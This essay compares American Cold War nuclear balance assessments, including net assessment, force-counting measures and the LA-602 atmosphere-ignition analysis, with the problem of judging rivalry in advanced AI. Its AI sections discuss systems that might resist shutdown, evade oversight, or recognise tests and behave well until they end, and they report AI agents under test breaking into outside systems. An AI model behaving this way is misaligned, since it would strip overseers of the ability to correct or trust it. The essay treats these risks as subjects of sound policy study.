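# Cold War nuclear balance assessments and what they offer for judging rivalry in dangerous AI

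## The assessors and what they were asked to judge

Nuclear balance assessment means comparing rival countries' nuclear forces and trying to work out what the comparison means. American officials, military officers and contract researchers did a great deal of it between the late 1940s and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. They worked in several offices, on different questions and for different superiors. Some counted missiles and bombers, some estimated how many people a war would kill on each side, and engineers at the weapons laboratories studied how a bomb might go off by accident. Some people who study the race to build advanced AI now look to this record for guidance, because it concerns two rivals whose competition could have destroyed them both.

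### Weapons, strikes and deterrence

By the late 1960s each side could reach the other's homeland with nuclear weapons in three ways. Long-range bombers took hours to arrive and, unlike missiles, could be called back. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which both countries kept mostly in underground silos, took about half an hour. Missiles on submarines were the most likely to survive an attack, because a submarine at sea is very hard to find. Analysts call all three forces "strategic" to distinguish them from shorter-range weapons meant for a battlefield. The strategic balance is how the two sides' strategic nuclear forces compare, by whatever measure the analyst states.

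A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the opponent, and a second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive it. Peacetime missile counts can be badly misleading because they don't show how many missiles would survive a first strike. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles in silos and a first strike would destroy 95 percent of them, leaving 50. Another has only 200 missiles, but they are on submarines and an attacker could find and destroy only one in ten, leaving 180. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the opponent expect unacceptable retaliation, so it depends almost entirely on how many missiles would survive.

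Two countries are mutually vulnerable when each can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. A related idea, first-strike stability, describes how little either side expects to gain in a crisis by striking first rather than waiting. Two countries with equal numbers of weapons can still lack this stability, for instance if both keep their bombers on a few exposed airfields.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and it kept a lead long afterward. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen ICBMs. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, at 1,054, and the Soviet Union passed that number around 1970. The United States stayed ahead in bombers, and also in warheads because it was the first to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. In November 1974,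 at Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in outline on an equal ceiling of 2,400 strategic missile launchers and bombers for each side. The two countries had reached rough parity, in which each led on some measures and neither could hope to escape retaliation.

### Net assessment and its founding papers

A crude comparison was enough for a president while the American lead was large. As the lead shrank, the quality of the comparison mattered more, and during these years President Richard Nixon's staff set up a programme of net assessment. Net assessment examines both sides of a competition together, including their asymmetries and trends, and is meant more to diagnose problems than to recommend solutions. An intelligence estimate usually covers only the opponent, and a budget study covers only one's own forces.

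Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, names four things that a net assessor studies. The first is trends, often over decades, because a small yearly rise in spending can add up to a large change. The second is doctrine, the way a military intends to fight. The third is asymmetries, areas where one side has a comparative advantage, as when one neighbour has the better air force and the other the better army. The fourth is scenarios, which analysts often play out as war games, to test how the balance might look 20 or 25 years on. Skypek drew partly on interviews with people from the Pentagon office that did this work, since much of the written record remains classified and newcomers learned the craft largely by apprenticeship.

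Andrew Marshall, an economist who joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, in 1949, was the person most responsible for it. He argued there in 1966 that one can estimate a country's military power only relative to that of another country or alliance. He also warned against relying on counts of troops and equipment. In 1940 the German army beat French and British forces that were at least its equal in numbers and equipment, because it used its forces in a new way.

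Marshall joined the staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and military policy, in 1972, and spent more than a year trying to get a first study ordered. The file *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973) contains his account of the delay. In August 1972 his group proposed comparing the efficiency and effectiveness of the American and Soviet military establishments. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird objected to giving the study to an interdepartmental group and to starting it before anyone had a well understood method. The second objection was fair, since Marshall himself thought the Pentagon's existing efforts had produced either nothing or mixed results.

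By 7 March 1973 Marshall was offering Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, five options, the last being to give up. He recommended a quiet understanding with Laird's successor, Elliot Richardson, to start with one limited study, perhaps of military manpower. Another option was a committee to define net assessment. Marshall thought the committee "not likely to produce much of value" and described it as a ploy to draw in the departments whose help he needed.

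Three weeks later Kissinger ordered the committee anyway. *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (Kissinger, 1973) gave an ad hoc group under Marshall until 15 May to define the process, discuss suitable topics and methods, and propose how agencies should report. The group concluded that net assessment should be used mainly for "diagnosis", meaning spotting and clearly describing new problems and opportunities in national security. Every senior official consulted except Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found the proposed procedure suitable. That summer, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, Kissinger announced Nixon's approval and set up a standing committee with members from the State Department, the Defense Department and the office of the Director of Central Intelligence.

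The first assessment under these rules concerned costs and capabilities. On 1 September Kissinger (1973), in *National Security Study Memorandum 186*, directed the Defense Department to compare what it cost the United States and the Soviet Union to produce, maintain and operate comparable military forces. He also wanted to know how the competition stood, where it was heading, and where the United States had significant advantages or disadvantages. The study would eventually cover every part of both militaries, including nuclear weapons, but it was to begin with ground forces, with a first report due on 1 November.

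Kissinger's order did not mention nuclear danger, whether the likelihood of an accident or the harm either side's weapons might do to their owner. Nor did he address any of the three papers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency whose laboratories designed the warheads. The group's definition was broad enough to include such questions, since an accident is plainly a national security problem, but the officials who founded the programme wanted help in a competition. Skypek observes that net assessors treat relations between states as inherently competitive, and an analyst who starts from that view will look for advantage more readily than for a danger both sides share.

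Marshall took the method to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1973, when he became Director of Net Assessment, a post he held until January 2015. His Office of Net Assessment remained small. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a defence of the office from a Washington think tank, puts its staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million.

Nuclear forces soon became one of its main subjects. Marshall (1974), in *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment*, told a rear admiral that James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, thought in terms of three key balances: the strategic balance, the balance of forces in Central Europe, and the naval balance. Marshall's criticisms of the Navy's draft show what he expected from an assessment. The Navy had compared American aircraft carriers one for one with Soviet missile ships and left out submarines armed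 with torpedoes. It had also claimed that the Soviet Union could outbuild the United States, although American yards produced 1,513,000 tons of naval ships between 1968 and 1972 and Soviet yards produced 511,000. Marshall still doubted that a fleet equal to the Soviet one would be enough, because the American navy had to keep sea lanes open, while the Soviet navy had the easier job of disrupting that effort.

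On 13 March 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office disestablished, its staff reassigned and its contracts ended, and he asked for a plan to rebuild it, due within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. In August 2026 the Pentagon Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* still listed the directorship among disestablished positions. A Washington Post report of October 2025, cited in the encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*, said that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, but the Historical Office's list does not support this.

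### Who did the rest of the work

Other bodies had been comparing forces for more than twenty years when Marshall's office opened, and most of the work on accidents and treaties always took place outside it.

More assessors worked on comparing forces than on any other task. From 1948, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group brought officers and civilian scientists together to advise the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense on how well particular weapons would perform. One of its early studies examined how many American bombers would get through to Soviet targets. RAND, which worked mainly for the Air Force, did the best-known early research on whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack on their bases. In the 1960s, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara relied on a staff of systems analysts, led by Alain Enthoven, who calculated what another missile or bomber would add and whether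 it was worth the price. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1960s, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small staff under the National Security Council, estimated what a nuclear war would do to the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that the results would be dreadful for both.

All of these analysts needed figures for the Soviet side. They got them largely from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which estimated the size, quality and cost of Soviet forces. In his March 1973 memorandum to Kissinger, Marshall complained that if his staff did its own studies, much of its effort would go into badgering the CIA for the right kind of material.

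Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico, was mainly responsible for studying accidents. Its engineers designed the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, including the switches and locks that control whether a weapon can fire. Their first concern was accidental nuclear detonation caused by a fault, a fire, a crash or mishandling. They also worked to prevent unauthorized use, the deliberate use of a weapon by someone without the authority to order it. Sandia's best-known safeguard against this was the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until the code is released. In 1958, RAND researcher Fred Iklé led an early study of both risks.

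Inadvertent war begins with a properly authorized decision based on a false alarm or a misreading. Engineers could do little to prevent it, because locks on weapons are designed to open when a launch is authorized. That task fell to the people who ran the warning systems and military commands, and partly to diplomats.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961, prepared American positions for negotiations with the Soviet Union. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation to the first strategic arms talks from 1969 to 1972. The CIA also helped the negotiators by judging whether the United States could detect cheating. Diplomats worked both on limits on forces and on risk-reduction measures, which are agreements that lower the chance of accident or misreading without limiting forces. One such agreement set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow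 in 1963.

### Loss of control of AI

In AI policy, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. It differs from misuse, where a person directs a system to do harm, and from an ordinary malfunction, which an operator can end by switching the system off. The main worry is about systems that can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such a system might pursue an aim its developers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it.

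People look for a Cold War precedent because AI developers face a similar problem. A company or government that fears a rival's lead has a reason to hurry, as does the rival, and this leaves both less time for testing and safeguards. But loss of control could harm every competitor, including the leader. American nuclear analysts had to think about both a rival and the danger in their own weapons, and few other rivalries are as well documented. The analysts left behind methods, numbers and a fair record of their mistakes.

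The comparison has an obvious weak point. A warhead has no aims. A larger arsenal brings more chances of an accident, but one accidental detonation would mostly harm the area around it, and would threaten both countries only if somebody mistook it for an attack. The leader in AI runs the most capable systems, so it may be the first to lose control of one, and the effects could spread beyond its borders. Marshall could ask who was ahead and leave Sandia's engineers to ask what the weapons might do to their owner. An assessor of AI rivalry has to ask both questions, because the answer to one may depend on the answer to the other.

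## Deciding who is harmed and how

An assessor who wants to judge danger as well as advantage must first list the ways an arsenal can hurt people, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. During the 1960s the US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a Soviet surprise attack could not catch all its bombers on the ground. But these flights also carried nuclear weapons over friendly countries, where the aircraft might crash. An analyst who considered only the Soviet threat would have counted the flights as purely beneficial.

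### Five nuclear dangers

| Danger | What sets it off | Who suffers | Does it take a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate war | A leader decides to attack | The victim, then the attacker if enough of the victim's weapons survive | Yes |
| Accidental detonation | A fault, a fire, a crash or mishandling | People near the weapon, usually the owner's own citizens or allies | No |
| Unauthorized use | Someone without authority fires a weapon | The target, and the owner if the target's government retaliates | Not always |
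| Inadvertent war | A leader orders an attack because of a false alarm or a misreading | Both sides | Yes |
| Physical side effects that nobody can confine | A detonation, even a test | Potentially anyone on earth | No |

The comparisons by Marshall's office bear mainly on deliberate war. They also bear somewhat on inadvertent war, since a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has less time to check whether an alarm is real. They are almost no help with accidental detonation, which could kill thousands of people even in a country with no enemies. Rivalry makes such accidents more likely, because it leads both sides to build more weapons and keep them readier to fire. Still, a country can reduce that danger on its own by fitting better switches to its weapons, but it can't do the same for inadvertent war, because the other side's warning system may fail.

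A weapon can have side effects even when it works as its owner intended. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, Reines (1947) estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many detonations it would take to pollute the air of the whole planet. In March 1954 fallout from Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Three decades later scientists warned of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate.

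### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

American physicists encountered the most extreme danger of this kind in July 1942, three years before they had a bomb, when a small group met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how one might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. The group expected the explosion to come from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, but Teller was also interested in fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. He hoped the heat of a fission bomb would set off fusion in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

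Then he asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Bethe recalled the moment in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. If two nitrogen nuclei fused, they would release a lot of energy, which might make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, at Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed more experiments. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely".

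Both sides had this worry. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the German armaments minister Albert Speer wrote in his memoirs that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether fission would stay under control and got no final answer.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the American argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. They reasoned that a fire in the air can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air loses it. So they calculated a ratio, which they called the safety factor:

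safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

If the ratio is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men had to guess at the gain. They guessed high, writing that where they were unsure they would adopt a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that nearly every pair of nuclei that touched would fuse, which meant giving the reaction a cross section, or effective target area, of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They also assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any of the common outcomes could release. In a second version of the calculation, they allowed for the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which makes fusion much rarer at low energies.

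In very hot air, nuclei lose energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to the X-rays, so their energy escapes.

The 2026 essay *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* describes the results. At lower temperatures, the air lost energy thousands of times faster than fusion could supply it. The ratio of loss to supply shrank as the temperature rose, falling to a minimum of only about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees.

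That margin would be alarmingly thin for life on earth if it were the only safeguard, but a bomb could not heat the air to anywhere near such a temperature. Nitrogen fusion throws out helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres through air, and a hot region much smaller than that would lose its energy before the reaction could take hold. Heating a sphere that size would have taken roughly 100 million times the Trinity bomb's usable energy. In such a large fireball, escaping X-rays would also take extra energy from the electrons, which would widen the margin further.

 

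The conclusion rests mainly on the heating argument. That argument hardly depends on how readily nitrogen fuses, the one quantity nobody had measured, and it leaves a very large margin for error.

That helps settle a disagreement about what the physicists knew before Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke observe that without measurements nobody could call ignition impossible. Bethe told Horgan he had been completely certain it would not happen, and during the test he worried only about whether a part he had helped design would work. He was recalling events from 46 years earlier, but the size of the energy shortfall makes his confidence reasonable.

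The analysis might still have left something out. In their abstract, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called a chain reaction in air impossible, but on their last page they said only that it was "unreasonable to expect" one. They added that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking.

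They had missed a reaction, though a far less dangerous one. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The designers of Castle Bravo made a more harmful omission. They treated one form of lithium in the bomb's fuel as nearly inert, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected.

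Oak Ridge National Laboratory did the further work in the early 1950s, using an accelerator it built to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the figures mattered. The nuclei fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Later measurements put the cross section below 1 barn, which would at least double the lowest safety factor.

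Nobody derived a probability of catastrophe from any of this, although a famous one exists. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had set a limit on the risk he would accept and had found the actual risk slightly below it. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives the limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million. Bethe said Buck had misunderstood Compton, and in 2000 he suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up. Kent points out that Compton never corrected the number and that nobody could have calculated it from LA-602.

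Even a made-up limit shows what its author might have found tolerable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent estimates that to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety rules, the risk of global catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in 10¹⁵ a year. He wants society to agree on a limit before any risky experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to judge whether it meets the limit. The Manhattan Project did neither, and Konopinski, who led the safety calculation, had proposed tritium as a bomb fuel at the same Berkeley meeting where Teller raised the alarm.

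### Where AI loss of control fits

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared definitions of loss of control and found that researchers disagree. Some mean any failure of reliable oversight, while others mean only cases with no clear path to regaining control. Apollo's *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots 12 scenarios by severity and persistence and sorts them into three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The severe cases are the ones to compare with the nuclear dangers.

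The dangers of AI resemble several nuclear dangers at once. Like a nuclear accident, loss of control can begin with the owner, without any rival being involved. Like unauthorized use, it involves actions that nobody in authority ordered, but the AI system itself takes them. A company might also release a system because it wrongly believes the system is safe, much as a president might launch missiles on a false alarm. And the harm could reach people who had no part in the decision, as in the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

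An AI system can cause harm before anyone decides to deploy it, because developers have to run it to train and test it, often with tools that let it act on other computers. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. A warhead in storage does nothing unless something goes wrong, and officials chose when and where to test nuclear weapons. An assessor who counted only released AI systems, as one might count deployed missiles, would miss the danger from those still being trained or tested.

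In AI, the abilities that put a developer ahead, such as carrying out long plans without help, would also make a runaway system hard to stop, whereas a nuclear lead did not make any single weapon harder to control. But the leader doesn't always run the greatest risk, because a lead can give it time for testing, while a follower may skip tests to catch up or steal a model it doesn't know how to supervise. Analysts use race models to try to work out which pressure is stronger.

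The most troublesome difference is that an AI system may act as an agent. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. This limits the ignition calculation as a model for AI. Konopinski and his colleagues could set an upper limit on what nitrogen might do because it behaves the same way whether or not it is observed, but a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well until the test was over.

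Harm from AI may also have no clear starting moment, unlike a nuclear detonation. In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the evidence. Nobody has a comparable way to detect a loss of control over AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that it will most likely emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over social, economic and other decisions.

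Human oversight can weaken that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. The experiment shows ordinary over-reliance rather than a system resisting its owners, but over-reliance could leave nobody paying attention if a system did resist.

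Private firms hold most of the technology, which changes who decides. In 1942 Oppenheimer could take his worry to one superior in one government project. If several companies each judge whether a new system is safe, the most optimistic one may decide for everyone. Some developers also let anyone download their models, and they cannot recall the copies.

Finally, possessing AI brings larger benefits than possessing nuclear weapons did. Nuclear weapons gave their owners deterrence and prestige but played no part in everyday work. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government that halted AI development would give up some of the expected gains in medicine and income along with any military advantage. How much it gave up would depend on how long the halt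 lasted and how quickly AI would otherwise have spread. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread. If AI spreads as slowly, waiting some months for better tests would sacrifice less than the leading developers fear.

### The dispute over how likely it is

*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal summary from Inside Privacy, lists evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown as the abilities that could lead to loss of control. Current systems may show early signs of these abilities, but experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is, and the international report gives no single figure.

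Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, are among those who warn of catastrophe. The best reason for their concern is that developers cannot directly inspect the aims that training gives these systems. A capable system with almost any long-term aim would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not achieve that aim afterwards. If it succeeded, its developers might not get another chance to correct its aims.

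Some sceptics think such a system is a long way off. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the world that human-level intelligence requires. Others think the danger is manageable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that audits, monitoring and limits on a system's access can keep people in charge. This is the stronger objection because it does not depend on AI progress stalling.

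Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, stand between the two camps. They treat loss of control as an emergency serious enough to plan for and recommend stronger safety cultures and secure-by-design systems.

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a 2026 petition that the Manhattan Project had gone ahead with its test despite thinking it might ignite the atmosphere. He feared that competition with China would push AI developers into taking similar risks. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* disputes this history, since the physicists had good grounds to rule out the danger before the test.

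The correction can support either side of the argument about AI. The physicists could compare two rates and show that a bomb fell short by a factor of millions. AI developers have no comparable calculation, so Zhao's analogy may understate the problem. A sceptic can answer that Teller began with a known reaction and a definite route to disaster, while warnings about AI leave much of the route unspecified. The two sides disagree most about whether people could regain control once a capable system began to resist them. The incidents so far cannot settle that, since developers contained them.

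## Comparing the two sides' forces

American analysts measured nuclear forces in more than a dozen ways, and by the mid-1970s which country seemed ahead depended largely on the measure they chose. At first they counted missiles and bombers. Then they weighted the counts by what each weapon could destroy, and eventually they simulated an attack and counted what was left.

The most thorough guide to these methods is the Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978). The Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear explosions for the Pentagon, paid for it. A 14-person working group that included Andrew Marshall chose its 13 measures, and the report lists the faults of each. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) had already applied many of the same measures to the years from 1965 to 1976.

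### Launchers and warheads

The simplest measure is the number of launchers, meaning missile silos, missile tubes on submarines, and long-range bombers. Analysts counted silos rather than missiles because a country could hide a spare missile more easily than a silo, and because reloading a silo took too long to matter in a first strike.

The American ICBM force stopped growing in 1967, and so did the submarine force, at 656 missile tubes. Even simple counts like these differed between assessments. The CIA dated the start of the Soviet lead to 1970 in ICBMs and to 1974 or 1975 in submarine tubes, while Santa Fe Corporation dated it to 1969 and 1973. The submarine dates may differ because Santa Fe included missiles on old diesel submarines and the CIA counted only those on nuclear-powered ones. Bomber counts depended on whether to include the Soviet Backfire. American officials thought it could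 reach the United States, while Soviet officials called it a medium bomber for use closer to home. Santa Fe drew one trend line with the Backfire and another without it.

Counting launchers also gives equal weight to very unequal weapons. A Minuteman III carried three independently aimed warheads and a Poseidon submarine missile carried about ten, yet each added only one to the launcher count. Counting warheads corrects for this. The older Polaris A-3 also carried three warheads, but analysts counted them as one because they all fell around a single target.

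Bombers were harder to count because their load depended on the mission. The CIA credited the later B-52 models with ten weapons (four bombs and six short-range missiles) because the Air Force had not bought enough missiles to fill every aircraft. Santa Fe described a load of four bombs and 20 missiles. The same aircraft could therefore count as 1, 10 or 24.

### Throw-weight and equivalent megatons

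Throw-weight is the weight a missile can deliver, including its warheads, any decoys, and the device that releases them. It shows how many warheads a country might eventually fit on its missiles. Soviet designers built large missiles, while the United States had chosen the small, cheap and more accurate Minuteman, so the Soviet Union led in throw-weight by a wide margin from the late 1960s. But the measure excludes bombers. When the CIA added the weight of the bombs and missiles that bombers carried, the two sides' totals were roughly equal.

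The energy of an explosion, its yield, is a poor guide to the damage it does to a city. Santa Fe Corporation derived a better one in three steps. The volume that the blast fills grows in proportion to the yield. The radius of that volume grows with the cube root of the yield. The area of ground affected grows with the square of the radius, which gives:

equivalent megatons = yield^(2/3)

with the yield in megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. A 20-megaton bomb therefore does only a little more than seven times the damage of a 1-megaton bomb.

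Equivalent megatonnage gives smaller warheads more weight relative to their yield. Ten 0.1-megaton warheads have the same total yield as one 1-megaton warhead, but each counts as 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.215 equivalent megatons, for a total of about 2.15. This is because spreading the explosions out wastes less energy on ground that one large explosion would hit with far more force than needed to destroy it.

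Both studies changed the exponent from 2/3 to 1/2 for warheads above 1 megaton, because a very large explosion extends beyond the edge of most cities. That lowers the 20-megaton bomb from 7.4 equivalent megatons to 4.5. The adjustment is sensible, but it lowered the Soviet total more than the American one, since Soviet warheads were generally larger. The CIA also warned that the measure came from calculations about attacks on American cities, and that calculations for Soviet cities would give a different value.

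Lethal area is a similar measure. It is the total area over which a force's weapons could produce a blast of 15 pounds per square inch (psi), enough to destroy reinforced buildings and most factories. By 1976 each country could do this to more than 29,000 square nautical miles of the other, or about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. The figure overstates the damage because it ignores overlapping explosions and irregular city boundaries. Even so, the totals were so large that it seems to have mattered little which country led on this measure.

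### Accuracy and the chance of destroying a silo

A missile silo is a small, very strong target, so an attacker needs accuracy more than yield. Analysts describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads will land. Counter-military potential combines the two:

counter-military potential = yield^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

with the CEP in nautical miles. Halving the CEP makes the result four times as large. To get the same gain from yield alone, a designer would have to multiply it by eight, because 8^(2/3) is 4. Santa Fe Corporation compared a 0.1-megaton warhead that typically missed by a quarter of a nautical mile with a 5-megaton warhead that missed by half a mile. The larger warhead had 50 times the yield but only 3.4 times the counter-military potential.

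The formula comes from a calculation of the chance that one warhead destroys one target, the single-shot kill probability. Santa Fe assumed that warheads scatter around the target in a bell-shaped pattern and that each has a fixed lethal radius. Inside this radius the silo is certain to fail, and outside it is certain to survive. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance of a kill is 50 percent, by the definition of CEP. If the radius is twice the CEP, the chance rises to about 94 percent. In general:

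kill probability = 1 − 0.5^(lethal radius ÷ CEP)²

The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield, and squaring its ratio to the CEP gives counter-military potential. Adding a term for the silo's strength gives the kill probability. The smaller warhead in Santa Fe's comparison has about a 14 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 1,000 psi. Halving the warhead's CEP raises that to 45 percent.

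Counter-military potential overstates the value of very accurate missiles. As the CEP approaches zero, the index approaches infinity, although no warhead can destroy a silo more than once. One extremely accurate weapon could dominate the total for a whole force. The CIA, which called its version the K factor, capped each weapon's score at 148 units. A warhead with that score would almost certainly destroy a 1,000 psi silo, so further accuracy would add nothing useful.

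### Who was ahead in 1976

The CIA's results show how much depended on the measure.

| Measure | Leader in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Missile launchers and bombers | Soviet Union |
| Equivalent megatons | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | Soviet Union |
| Throw-weight plus bomber payload | Roughly equal |
| Lethal area | Soviet Union |
| Missile warheads | United States |
| Missile warheads plus bomber weapons | United States |
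| K factor (yield and accuracy) | United States |
| Silos that ICBMs could be expected to destroy | United States |

Because the two countries built different kinds of forces, the Soviet Union led on measures that depended on the size and number of missiles, and the United States led on those that depended on accuracy and the number of warheads. The United States had led on every simple count in 1965, but by 1976 senators who wanted more missiles and senators who wanted fewer could both cite accurate figures to support their case.

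The last row of the table comes closest to measuring the ability to perform a military task, but it depends on an arbitrary cutoff. The CIA counted a warhead only if one or two of its type had at least an even chance of destroying a silo, which requires a single-shot kill probability of at least 29.3 percent. A force of warheads with a probability of 29 percent would score zero. The CIA also assumed that every silo could withstand 1,000 psi, although it believed that most Soviet silos were weaker. It presented the result as a trend in weapons' capability and warned readers not to use it to judge how vulnerable silos had been in earlier years.

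Santa Fe Corporation projected that in 1986 the Soviet Union would still lead by 3.8 to 1 in ICBM throw-weight and 2.1 to 1 in equivalent megatons, while the United States would still lead in warheads and average accuracy. These forecasts relied on estimates of Soviet plans and on an arms control agreement that the two countries had not yet signed.

### From counts to simulated exchanges

Analysts simulated a first strike to learn what would survive, counted the remaining weapons, and then reversed the roles. They called such measures dynamic, as opposed to static counts.

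The calculation can be done by hand. Suppose an attacker fires two 0.1-megaton warheads at each of 1,000 silos that can withstand 1,000 psi. The CEP is an eighth of a nautical mile (about 230 metres), and 85 percent of the warheads work. A working warhead has a 45.5 percent chance of destroying its silo, so each warhead fired has a 39 percent chance (0.85 × 0.455). The chance that a silo survives both is 0.613 × 0.613, or 37.6 percent, so about 376 silos remain. The table shows how the result changes when one of these made-up inputs is 20 percent worse for the attacker.

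| Change | Silos surviving out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 376 |
| Silos 20 percent stronger | 418 |
| Yield 20 percent lower | 428 |
| Reliability 20 percent lower (68 instead of 85 percent) | 477 |
| CEP 20 percent larger | 501 |

Santa Fe Corporation ran a similar test on the actual forces of 1978, changing accuracy, yield and silo strength one at a time. The number of surviving missiles depended most on accuracy, which was hard to know. Estimates of Soviet accuracy came from intelligence. Even American accuracy was uncertain, because the few test flights followed restricted routes to restricted impact areas, and errors in maps or in models of the earth's gravity could send a missile off course on an untested route.

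Silo strength mattered a good deal over a longer period, because both countries rebuilt their silos. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985), which surveys more than 40 exchange models, gives the example of a moderately accurate American missile aimed at a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 psi. If the Soviet Union strengthened the silo to 2,000 psi, the same missile would probably no longer be able to destroy it.

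Santa Fe made several assumptions that favoured the attacker. It used the 85 percent reliability figure for both countries. It ignored fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another arriving nearby, on the grounds that an attacker could avoid this by careful timing. It also assumed that the defender would wait for the warheads to land. If the defender launched its missiles on warning instead, the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos, but the risk of war by false alarm would be greater.

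Changing which side was assumed to strike first could reverse the result of a comparison. Leitenberg points out that the Soviet Union kept a larger share of its force in silos, so it would lose a larger share of that force if the United States attacked. But it also had enough accurate ICBM warheads to aim two at every American silo, which the United States could not do to Soviet silos. The supposed "window of vulnerability" was based on calculations of this Soviet strike. Leitenberg thought most published estimates of American losses were greatly exaggerated because they left out the uncertainties, and that the same doubts applied to American plans for attacking Soviet silos.

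*Fighting a Long Nuclear War* (Branch, 1984) describes the usual American assumption that a surprise attack would destroy every submarine in port and every bomber not ready to take off. On an ordinary day, about 70 percent of the bombers were not ready. In a crisis, nearly all of both forces could be made ready. An analyst could therefore make the American retaliation look weak or strong by choosing whether the war began on an ordinary day or during a crisis.

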